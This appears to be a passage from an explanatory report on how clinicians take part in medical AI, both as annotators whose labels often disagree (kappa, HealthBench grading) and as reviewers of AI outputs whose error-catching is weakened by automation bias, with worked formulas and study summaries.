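When the labels differ, the team can take a vote, ask a senior colleague to decide, or have the annotators discuss the case. Voting is quick, but it discards the minority's answer along with any good reason behind it. Discussion can reveal a detail that one reader missed, though a confident colleague may also talk the others out of a correct answer. In Liu and colleagues' study, a second pathologist reviewed unclear samples, and the two pathologists changed a result only if they agreed. If they still had no answer, the laboratory ran a genetic test on the tumour, which provided new evidence that a vote or discussion could not.

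The settled answers become the training labels or, for test cases, the reference standard. The developers' software usually treats a label decided by six votes to five the same as a unanimous one.

### How much of the agreement is luck

Two readers who look at mostly normal scans will agree on most of them even if neither is any good at finding disease. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this. It compares the agreement observed, *p*ₒ, with the agreement that chance would produce, *p*ₑ:

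κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two radiologists each read the same 200 scans, each calls 20 of them positive, and they agree on 170. Observed agreement is 170/200, or 85%. If each picked 20 scans at random, both would call a scan positive 10% × 10% = 1% of the time and negative 90% × 90% = 81% of the time, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

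Kappa is so low because the radiologists agree on only 5 positive scans, compared with 165 negative ones, and each calls another 15 positive that the other calls negative. A model trained on one reader's positives would therefore learn a largely different definition of the disease from a model trained on the other's. If each reader had called 100 scans positive, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, so the percentage of agreement means little without the share of positive cases.

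Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. The words researchers use to describe kappa values are less reliable than the values themselves. On the scales that Sylolypavan and colleagues use, 0.3 is "minimal" agreement for Cohen's kappa but "fair" agreement for Fleiss' kappa.

Low agreement is common among specialists. Sylolypavan and colleagues cite earlier studies with kappas of 0.34 for pathologists classifying certain breast lesions, 0.28 for psychiatrists diagnosing major depression, and 0.38 for experts identifying a pattern in brain-wave recordings from intensive care.

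### Eleven consultants and their models

Sylolypavan and colleagues studied how such disagreement affects models trained on the resulting labels. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital had each labelled the same 60 hourly patient records, drawn at random from 80,291. Each record contained six values: the doses of two drugs that support the circulation, the oxygen supplied, the oxygen level in the blood, the blood pressure and the heart rate. The consultants rated how ill the patient was on a scale from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable).

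The researchers trained a separate model on each of the eleven consultants' labels, then ran all the models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland. Half came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive and half from the last hour before a patient died there. The models' ratings of these patients showed low agreement, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.255 and a range from −0.01 to 0.48. They agreed less about patients who left alive (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than about those who died (0.267). The choice of annotator could therefore affect whether a patient looked ready to leave.

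The usual remedy, a majority vote of all eleven consultants, worked badly. A model trained on the voted labels classified 25.4% of the Swiss cases correctly. The researchers did better by first checking how "learnable" each consultant's labels were. They trained a model on four fifths of a consultant's labels, tested whether it could predict the remaining fifth, and repeated this for every fifth. When they limited the vote to consultants whose labels scored above 0.7 on this check, the resulting model classified 43.8% of the cases correctly.

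This check finds consultants who apply a consistent rule, but a consistent rule can be wrong. It also doesn't show which of two consistent consultants to follow. Of two of the most learnable consultants, one put 3% of the records in the middle category, C, and the other put 37% there. The models trained on their labels agreed with a kappa of only 0.27. The researchers also doubt that deferring to the most senior expert would solve the problem, but their evidence is thin. The data were anonymous, so they could not tell who was senior and relied on an indirect comparison of model scores.

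The low accuracy is less informative than the disagreement, partly because there were only sixty training records. The consultants had rated how ill patients were and had not predicted discharge or death, yet the researchers counted a model as right about a discharge only if it answered A, and about a death only if it answered E. The consultants had also judged single snapshots, whereas intensive-care doctors normally follow a trend. When the researchers used five hours of readings and a more forgiving cut-off, average agreement about deaths rose to 0.587, but agreement about live discharges reached only 0.284.

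### Fewer labels, and labels that a machine drafts

Expert time is expensive, so developers try to use less of it. In active learning, experts label the cases where the model's predictions are least certain. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 unlabelled mammograms. Radiologists label 200, and developers train a first model on them. The model estimates the chance of cancer in each of the other 9,800, and the radiologists next label the 100 with estimates closest to 50%. Labelling a mammogram that the model already rates at 1% would probably improve it less. The developers retrain the model and repeat the cycle until further labels bring little improvement.

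If a model is confidently wrong about a type of cancer, the method will not send those cases to annotators. The cases it does send may be the ones on which annotators are least reliable. In a 2015 study of breast biopsies, pathologists' diagnoses matched the reference 75.3% of the time overall but only 48% of the time for atypia, a borderline condition. Developers who spend their whole budget on borderline cases may therefore need several opinions on each, which reduces the saving. They also need a separate test set that reflects the hospital's ordinary patients, since the model selected its training cases for their difficulty.

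Other methods use a few labels to train on many cases. Hoebers and colleagues describe semi-supervised learning, in which a "teacher" component learns from the labelled cases and its predictions guide a "student" component that trains on both labelled and unlabelled cases. This gives each human label more influence, including any that are mistaken.

A machine can also propose labels for people to correct. The review *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* gives the example of Cellpose 2.0, which outlines cells in microscope images. The user makes small corrections, the model adjusts to them at once, and even non-experts can quickly train a version for their own images. The review calls such human correction indispensable because AI annotation has limitations, citing Sylolypavan and colleagues. Their results don't fit that conclusion well, because the inconsistency they measured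 was among the experts who would make the corrections.

Correcting a machine's draft also differs from labelling an image from scratch, because the annotator sees the machine's answer first. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study of skin damage around wounds, notes that people with less training and confidence may gain most from AI support but are also more prone to accept its false recommendations. If that holds for annotation, less trained annotators, who cost less to hire, are also more likely to leave the machine's errors in the labels. A team can test for this by having some annotators label a sample without seeing the draft.

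### Ranking, correcting and grading answers

A language model's answer to a patient has no single correct label, so clinicians judge whole answers, which they can rank, correct or grade.

A clinician ranks two answers to the same question by picking the better one, which produces preference data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Lazaros and colleagues describe it, developers turn such preferences or critiques into a reward that steers further training. They commonly fit a second model that gives each answer a score *r*, chosen so that the probability of a clinician preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means that about 73% of choices go to A. The developers then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. A ranking does not record why the clinician preferred an answer, so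 if clinicians tend to pick the longer one because it looks thorough, the training will reward length. If both answers are dangerous, the ranking still records one of them as better.

Correcting takes longer but shows what was wrong. A clinician might change a dose or add a warning, and the edited answer becomes an example for the model to imitate. It is unclear how long doctors can keep improving the best models' answers this way. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that, in tests, physicians' edits improved answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models. By April 2025, unedited answers from newer models outscored those of physicians.

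Grading uses a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer either meets or does not. For a message about chest pain, a clinician might give 10 points for advising an emergency call, give 4 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and subtract 8 for suggesting a wait until morning. An answer that advises the call but also says it would be fine to wait until morning earns 2 of the 14 possible points. Once the clinician has written the rubric, software can use it to grade any number of answers.

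### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, and the model under test has to write the next reply in each. According to HLTH (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who had worked in 60 countries and covered 26 specialties. The physicians decided what a good answer should contain by writing a rubric for each conversation and weighting its criteria by importance. The rubrics contain 48,562 unique criteria, or about ten per conversation. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, reports that a language-model pipeline generated most of the conversations, which OpenAI then filtered for relevance and realism. The language model GPT-4.1 grades the replies against the physicians' criteria.

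To check the automatic grader, OpenAI had physicians judge a sample of answers against 34 general criteria for important behaviour, such as referring an emergency. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the resulting 60,896 judgements, which came from 186 of the physicians. In each case, physicians judged whether one answer met one criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since they chose "met" 77% of the time, two of them would have agreed by chance in about 65% of cases. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore roughly 0.36 if every case had two graders, as 94% did.

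Borgohain and Mariathas report that, in HealthBench's own figures, agreement between physicians is 55% to 75%, and agreement between GPT-4.1 and physicians is in the same range. These figures are lower than 77.5%, probably because they are macro F1 scores, which give the rarer "not met" judgements as much weight as the common "met" ones. OpenAI could fairly say that its grader agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. The grader is therefore a reasonable substitute for one physician, but its grades could still be wrong.

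Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying graders, and the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points, which suggests that a few careless or harsh graders were not the main cause. Differences in general leniency between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from particular combinations of physician, answer and criterion, or from chance. Two physicians can each approve 77% of answers and still approve different ones, so a project manager who compares only their approval rates will miss the disagreement.

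Missing information was the clearest cause they found. In a separate process, a group had already tagged the conversations by type of uncertainty. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the medical question had no settled answer, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations without uncertainty. A possible reason is that physicians can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty even when they can't agree on the diagnosis. Clearer conversations would therefore reduce disagreement only slightly, since these tags explained about 3% of the variation in it.

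No physician graded the same case twice, so it is also unknown how often they would have disagreed with their own grades. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same biopsy again repeated their own diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time.

OpenAI followed HealthBench in April 2026 with HealthBench Professional, which tests how well chatbots help clinicians with consultations, documentation and research. Physicians wrote the conversations this time. Corti, which sells a competing product, says in *Symphony outperforms OpenAI on HealthBench* that the benchmark has 525 tasks and that at least three physicians wrote and settled the criteria over three rounds of review. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the examples came from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses.

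Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 on the new test, and GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0. OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it, so the lead needs outside confirmation. The physicians' low score is still interesting, because other physicians wrote the criteria. Either the doctors who answered left out things their colleagues consider important, or the rubrics give points for a completeness that a busy doctor would not attempt. The difference matters a good deal if developers train models to score well on the rubrics.

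Physicians do different shares of the work in other recent tests. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), experts made 12,747 ratings of 4,249 actions that a doctor might take across 100 cases, an average of three ratings per action, which allows a majority where two graders could tie. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), clinicians wrote 333 simulated patient encounters and used a language model to polish and format the narrative. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) goes further and has a language model write the grading criteria. The model is also instructed to verify the reference answer's conclusions before repeating them, a check that a clinician might be expected to make.

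### How clinicians' errors enter the model

Supervised training rewards a model for matching the labels, even when they are wrong. Suppose radiologists label 1,000 old mammograms, 100 of which show cancer, and miss 10 cancers that share the same faint pattern. The model learns from those 10 labels to treat the pattern as normal. If the same radiologists also label the test images and miss the pattern again, the test counts a model's failure to find these cancers as correct and a better model's detections as false alarms.

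Errors that annotators share do the most damage. Individual errors partly cancel out over many examples, although Sylolypavan and colleagues cite studies in which they reduced accuracy and increased the number of examples a model needed. A majority vote can remove one annotator's error, but it keeps an error that most annotators make. Developers can correct shared errors only with evidence that doesn't depend on the annotators' judgement, such as a biopsy or a record of which women developed cancer over the next two years. No such evidence exists for some questions, including whether an answer to a worried patient was suitably cautious.

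Disagreement in the reference standard also makes test results hard to interpret. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a calculation by Chen, Mermel and Liu that an AI's measured agreement with a standard could fall anywhere between 40% and 100% if experts would reproduce that standard only 70% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas would keep the whole spread of expert answers, so that a test can distinguish a model that made a mistake from one that gave an answer that a minority of physicians also gave.

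### Whether expert labelling puts a clinician in the loop

Some writers use "human in the loop" for this work. *PhysicianBench* (2026) uses the term "human-in-the-loop process" for a review in which 11 physicians checked 100 test tasks for AI agents and approved or rejected each proposed change to the text. The physicians decided which changes were accepted, but only while the test was being made, so their role resembled that of the expert in Holzinger's interactive learning.

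There is a reasonable case for the broad usage. Lazaros and colleagues count any human input that has an operational effect on a model's development as human in the loop, and annotators' work has such an effect. OpenAI claims in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, and that feedback from a network of more than 260 physicians informs how it responds. If so, those physicians may influence more medical advice than any hospital's staff.

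However, they cannot protect the person who is asking. The network had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses by June 2026, while ChatGPT handled billions of health messages a week. A physician who taught the model to recognise the warning signs of a stroke will not know when it misses them in somebody's message. She can't ask that person a question or call an ambulance. If she hears of the failure later, she can help correct the model for other users.

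OpenAI does not treat this work as a replacement for a clinician at the time of care. On its help page for *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, it tells users that they remain responsible for all care decisions and should verify information independently as appropriate.

If clinicians worked on a model only as annotators, the manufacturer should say that they labelled the training data or graded the model's answers. The phrase "clinician in the loop" would lead a hospital to assume that someone will look at each result. The manufacturer can also report how many clinicians took part, how well they agreed and how the team resolved disagreements, which helps a hospital judge the model.

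## Clinicians who check an output before it is used

Unlike an annotator, a clinician who reviews an output works on a case that is still open and can stop an error before it reaches the patient. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians shifting from decision-makers to AI reviewers and becoming "the final filter". It cautions that this relies on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. How well they catch errors depends largely on what they can compare the output with, which differs between a visit note, a drafted reply and a marked-up image.

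### What the reviewer can check against

An AI scribe turns the conversation between doctor and patient into a draft note for the medical record. The doctor checks this fluent draft against her memory of the visit. A check that didn't depend on memory would need the recording or a transcript, and a record of anything nobody said aloud, such as what she felt when she pressed on the patient's abdomen.

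Omissions are the hardest errors to see in a note. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the AI missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so concluded that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. Someone who read only the note would have found the reasoning sound. People also remember information better when they produce it themselves, and AHRQ warns that clinicians who rely on scribes may recall fewer details than if they had written the notes. Replaying a 15-minute visit would let the doctor find omissions, but it would use up the time the scribe was meant to save.

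Drafted replies answer messages that patients send through the clinic's secure website, or portal. The reviewer sees the message and the draft, and can send the draft, edit it or write her own reply. To check the draft properly, she has to look up recent results, current drugs and allergies in the patient's record. She may also need to work out who wrote the message. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test of GPT-4 on messages from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. When a parent or other proxy had written the message, the model recognised this 76% of the time. It disclosed confidential information unprompted in fewer than 1% of cases, but a reviewer who assumes that the teenager is writing could easily miss such a disclosure.

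AI-drafted replies to patients save little time. Researchers at New York University found that drafts cut about 20 seconds from a reply, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted an answer to every message, including the 80% that received no response, which gave the professionals more to review. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts. In live pilots, few clinicians took up the drafts, nearly all drafts needed editing, and the measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Editing a draft may even take longer than writing a reply, according to researchers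 who analysed 146,000 portal conversations (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026).

A radiologist can check a marked-up image against the original scan underneath. She can look at any spot the program has circled, but she will find one it missed only by reading the whole image as though the program weren't there. Outlines used for measurements are harder to check than they look. In the aortic scans that Pasquetti and colleagues review, the surgeon needs the vessel's width at right angles to its course, because a slanted slice makes the vessel look too wide. She can see at a glance that the outline follows the aorta, but to verify the width she has to measure it again. Outlining by hand is slow, and two experts may draw the boundary differently.

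The sign-off records who approved the output and when, and the software may also log edits and reviewing time. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend using these logs to find recurring faults in the drafts. But light editing, like a log with no interventions, can mean either that the drafts were good or that the reviewer missed their faults, so the hospital also needs someone else to check a sample of the approved outputs against the evidence.

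### How many errors remain after review

A reviewer can miss the AI's errors and can also spoil outputs that were correct. Let *e* be the share of outputs that the AI gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes. After review, the share of outputs with an error is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the errors she missed and the second is the errors she introduced.

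Suppose an AI writes 1,000 notes and gets 5% of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 60% of the faulty notes but introduces errors into 1% of the correct ones. She then fixes 30 of the 50 faulty notes and adds errors to an average of 9.5 of the 950 correct ones. Review therefore reduces the number of faulty notes from 50 to 29.5.

Now suppose a better AI gets only 1% of its notes wrong, and the reviewer, who rarely sees an error, catches 30% of the errors. Out of 1,000 notes, she corrects 3 of the 10 faulty ones and misses 7. She still wrongly changes 1% of the 990 correct notes, which adds 9.9 errors. After her review, 16.9 notes are wrong, compared with 10 before it.

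Review reduces the number of errors only when *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. With the first AI, a reviewer who spoils 1% of correct notes has to catch more than 19% of the errors. With the second, she has to catch more than 99%, which is too much to expect of anyone. Making her more reluctant to change notes would be more realistic. If she spoiled only one correct note in a thousand and still caught only 30% of the errors, 8 errors would remain of the original 10.

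The lower catch rate in the second case is hypothetical, but there is reason to expect one. AHRQ describes automation complacency, the tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially when they are highly reliable. A hospital that buys a more accurate model therefore can't assume that its reviewers will keep catching the same share of errors.

The formula also gives every error equal weight. If the reviewer catches tenfold overdoses and introduces clumsy sentences, review may still be worthwhile in the second case. Given the error counts in that case, review prevents as much harm as it adds if a caught error would have done 3.3 times as much harm as an introduced one.

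### Wrong marks and missing marks

In the best-known experiment on reviewers of images, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that inexperienced readers chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

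The wrong suggestions clearly misled people, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret. It is the difference between results with good advice and results with bad advice, so part of it comes from the help that good advice gave. The suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

Researchers get a cleaner measure when the same people read the same images with and without AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers this way on 20 scans of the brain's arteries. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm, a bulge in the vessel wall. Inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the false marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers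 did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. This result is more encouraging about experience than the mammogram study, but 30 readings per group is a small sample.

Missing marks can do as much damage as false ones. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service each read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they read alone and 39% with the AI. The one cancer among the 892 unmarked images in the screening example at the start was this kind of miss. The study was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the exact figures may not apply in a clinic.

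Some studies define automation bias more loosely. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 study of trainee radiologists, scored a response as biased if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. This also counts trainees who would have made the same mistake without the AI. The tendency to follow wrong advice is also not specific to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians did about equally badly whether the researchers attributed the same wrong advice to an AI or to a human expert.

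The Swedish MASAI trial gives a better picture of ordinary practice because it tested a working system. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. According to Sánchez, the AI-supported readers found more cancers (6.4 against 5.0 per 1,000 women), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers found between screening rounds, which include those that screening had missed, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Automation bias may well have delayed some women's diagnoses, but it did not outweigh the AI's benefit. These totals don't separate the radiologists' corrections from the AI's own successes, so they can't be used to estimate *c*.

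### Faulty drafts and faulty advice

Text gives the reviewer less to look at than an image does. Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation in which 20 primary-care doctors handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. According to the PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each faulty draft, and the average doctor missed two thirds of them. Only one doctor addressed the problems in all four. Yet 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use, so a hospital would learn little about errors by asking its doctors whether they are happy with the drafts.

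These doctors caught about a third of the errors. When 4 of 18 drafts are faulty, a reviewer who catches a third of the errors still helps if she introduces errors into fewer than 9.5% of the good drafts. If only 2% of the drafts were faulty, at the same catch rate, she would have to introduce errors into fewer than 0.7% of the good ones.

Training in the use of AI does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that began in June 2025. According to Sánchez, its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Both groups could consult a language model's suggestions on six cases. One group's suggestions were unaltered, but the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's suggestions for three of the cases. Under the protocol, *Trust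 or Verify?*, assessors graded the answers without knowing which group a physician was in. The physicians with the faulty suggestions reasoned less accurately, even though consulting the model was optional. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect without removing it.

Another paper, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites evidence that bad advice can be worse than none. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals, incorrect AI recommendations made diagnoses significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

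In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built and tested CORA, a program that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports on skin disease and answers questions with citations. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each took 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the physicians answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

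That result is good for a tool meant to help physicians, but it looks worse if the physicians are there to check the tool. Calculating from the published counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians gave the right final answer in 31 of those. In the 644 decisions where CORA was right, they gave a wrong final answer in 67, mostly because they kept their own mistaken first answer. Their final answers therefore included 128 errors, compared with 92 in CORA's output.

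The table puts these results and those of Dratsch and colleagues into the terms of the formula, per 1,000 outputs.

| Reviewers | AI errors before review | Share of AI errors caught (*c*) | Share of correct outputs replaced by a wrong answer (*f*) | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers | 300 | 19.8% | 20.3% | 383 |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced readers | 300 | 45.5% | 17.7% | 287 |
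| Chanda and colleagues, physicians | 125 | 33.7% | 10.4% | 174 |

The values of *f* are much higher than the 1% in the invented cases. These people were giving their own answers to hard questions, and a doctor who approves or edits a finished draft would probably change less. CORA also had an advantage, because the questions came from public collections that its underlying language model may have seen in training. On recent case reports that it could not have seen, a version of CORA built on Llama 4, the model family used with the physicians, answered only 62.2% of questions correctly. Those questions called for free-text answers, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. But if CORA made 378 errors per 1,000 answers and the physicians' *c* and *f* stayed the same, there would be about 315 errors after review. The same people can therefore reduce errors when they check a weak program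 but add errors when they check a strong one. Whether doctors with AI decide better than either alone depends on more than error checking.

### When the AI takes the history

Vedadi and colleagues at Google tested a form of review in which an AI interviews the patient and a physician must approve any advice. Their system, guardrailed AMIE, is a restricted version of the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a conversational system for diagnosis. One component asks the patient about symptoms by text chat. A second checks every message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or a recommendation for that patient. A third turns the conversation into a SOAP note and drafts a message with the proposed diagnosis and next steps.

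The reviewing physician then opens a screen called the clinician cockpit, which shows the full transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. She can edit the note and the draft before she either signs off the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The advice reaches the patient only after her sign-off, but no physician reads the patient's conversation with AMIE until it is over.

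In the study, actors played patients in 60 scripted cases. They went through each case with AMIE, with early-career primary-care physicians, and with a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Both human groups worked under the same restrictions as AMIE. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing which came from the AI. The researchers told them to act as if they would be responsible for the patient. Another 19 physicians rated the results.

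The reviewers approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 cases. Reviewing took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. Reviewing AMIE's work took slightly longer than reviewing the human clinicians' work, probably because AMIE wrote longer notes. Physicians said in interviews that reviewing took considerable effort.

Their edits did not improve AMIE's diagnoses overall. Independent raters judged that the edits improved the diagnosis in 4 cases, worsened it in 13 and left its quality unchanged in 43. The formula predicts this when the first draft is good, because there are few errors to remove and many correct statements to spoil. For both human groups, the edits tended to improve the diagnosis. An automatic grader found that AMIE's leading diagnosis matched the scripted one in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for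 the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

Alternatively, reviewers and raters may have had different readers in mind, as Vedadi and colleagues suspect. The reviewers often shortened AMIE's notes, for example by deleting its justification of the diagnosis. A rater might mark that down, although a busy colleague would welcome it. But the raters approved of the reviewer's decision in only half of AMIE's cases, and their most common complaint was that the reviewer had not edited the notes appropriately.

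The study's qualitative evaluation found that reviewers did consistently correct confabulations, which are statements in AMIE's notes that the conversation did not support. AMIE's confabulation rate was 12.5%, compared with 21% and 14.3% for similar memory errors by the two human groups. The transcript was on the same screen, so reviewers could check any sentence they doubted.

The transcript was less useful for questions that AMIE had not asked. The scripts listed ten "red flag" symptoms per case that might point to something serious, and AMIE covered 64.2% of them on average, more than either human group. Good clinicians would not normally ask about all ten, but a reviewer who wanted to know about a symptom AMIE had not covered could only request a follow-up consultation. Several reviewers said they would have liked to contact the patient directly, and some of their decisions might have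 been different if they could have. The study also used actors and text alone, so nobody could examine a patient.

### Errors that reviewers catch

CORA's reviewers were also good at catching some errors. In 25 cases, CORA was wrong, a physician had first answered correctly, and she judged that none of the citations supported CORA's answer. The physician kept her own answer in 23 of them. As with AMIE's confabulations, the reviewer could compare the output with something she could read herself.

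Sánchez suggests a similar explanation for why AI has helped more in reading images than in open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can easily inspect a flagged region, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. He presents this as a hypothesis, since no trial in his review tested it directly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research consistent with this, in which people deferred more to the algorithm as its output became harder to verify.

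If this is right, giving reviewers a quick way to check will help more than asking them to be more careful. A scribe might link each sentence of the note to the moment in the recording it came from. A portal might show the latest potassium result next to a draft that mentions potassium, though neither feature would show reviewers what the draft leaves out.

### Judging before seeing the AI

A reviewer who writes down her own answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both groups diagnosed better than physicians using conventional resources. This result is not evidence that the order alone decides whether AI helps.

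Answering first also doesn't fully protect the reviewer. Every physician in the CORA study did so, yet when they were right and CORA was wrong, they still abandoned the right answer in 17 of 48 cases. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave their reasons for revising their ratings of mammograms after seeing the AI's. Some had noticed a finding they had overlooked, while others trusted the AI more than themselves. When trainees changed only how confident they were, trust in the AI was the main reason.

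If the reviewer judges a case before seeing the AI's output, and the software stores her answers from before and after, the hospital can see how often the AI changed her mind and whether the change was for the better. However, she has to do the work herself before she gets any help. This may be acceptable for a mammogram, which she has to read anyway, but it would defeat the purpose of having AI draft a visit note, because she would have to write the note herself first.

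### Sources and explanations

Citations that seemed to support CORA's answer helped physicians when the answer was right but misled them when it was wrong. When physicians had been wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they judged that at least one citation supported it, and 34% of the time if they did not. When physicians had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer 92% of the time if no citation seemed to support CORA's, but only 34.8% of the time if one did, giving up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

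Chanda and colleagues treat this as a safety risk of citations, which seems sensible, but their design can't establish that the citations caused it. The physicians themselves decided whether a source supported CORA's answer. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have read the source more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately. No group saw CORA's answers without sources, so the study shows how physicians used citations but not how much the citations added.

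Explanations from the AI itself have been less helpful to clinicians checking its output. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* gave physicians a first attempt at a case, a second after they saw a language model's answer, and a third after they saw its reasoning. When the answer was biased, their second attempts often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates in that study are very imprecise. Still, it isn't surprising that an explanation from the model that made an error is less help in finding it than a transcript or a laboratory result.

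### Warnings and confidence signals

A general warning that a system is unreliable seems to do little to help clinicians catch its errors. In a chest X-ray experiment cited in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians followed incorrect advice even when the researchers had given them such a warning. The warning applies equally to every case, so it doesn't help the reviewer decide which outputs to check more closely.

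A confidence signal for each case might work better. Sheikh, Alizai and colleagues set up a randomised trial of this idea in which 72 AI-trained physicians judged six cases alongside ChatGPT-5.1. DecenTrialz's registry entry, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, describes an intervention that combines information about the model's baseline accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Because the physicians receive both together, a hospital cannot use the comparison to decide which one to install.

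Confidence signals also change how people treat the outputs that carry no warning. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are faulty and reviewers normally catch 60% of them, or 30. The software then flags 100 drafts, including 30 of the faulty ones. If reviewers catch 80% of the flagged errors and 40% of the other 20, they catch 32. If they relax further and catch only 20% of the unflagged errors, the total falls to 28, which is fewer than they caught without the flags. The eye-tracking study gives some reason to worry about this, since its readers missed more cancers when the AI had left them unmarked.

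### Planting known errors

A hospital can also plant errors in a reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer finds. Biro and colleagues used this method in a simulation. Neither their study nor the other experiments with planted errors tested whether planting them regularly makes people more vigilant, so for now there is better evidence for using planted errors to measure reviewers' performance than to improve it.

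Measuring one reviewer's catch rate takes a fair number of planted errors. If she finds 12 out of 20, her catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The planted errors should resemble the AI's real errors, including omissions, and be rare enough that she doesn't come to expect one on every page. The software must also withdraw any planted error she misses. In Biro's simulation, the doctors missed most of the faulty drafts, and in a live clinic those messages would have gone to patients.

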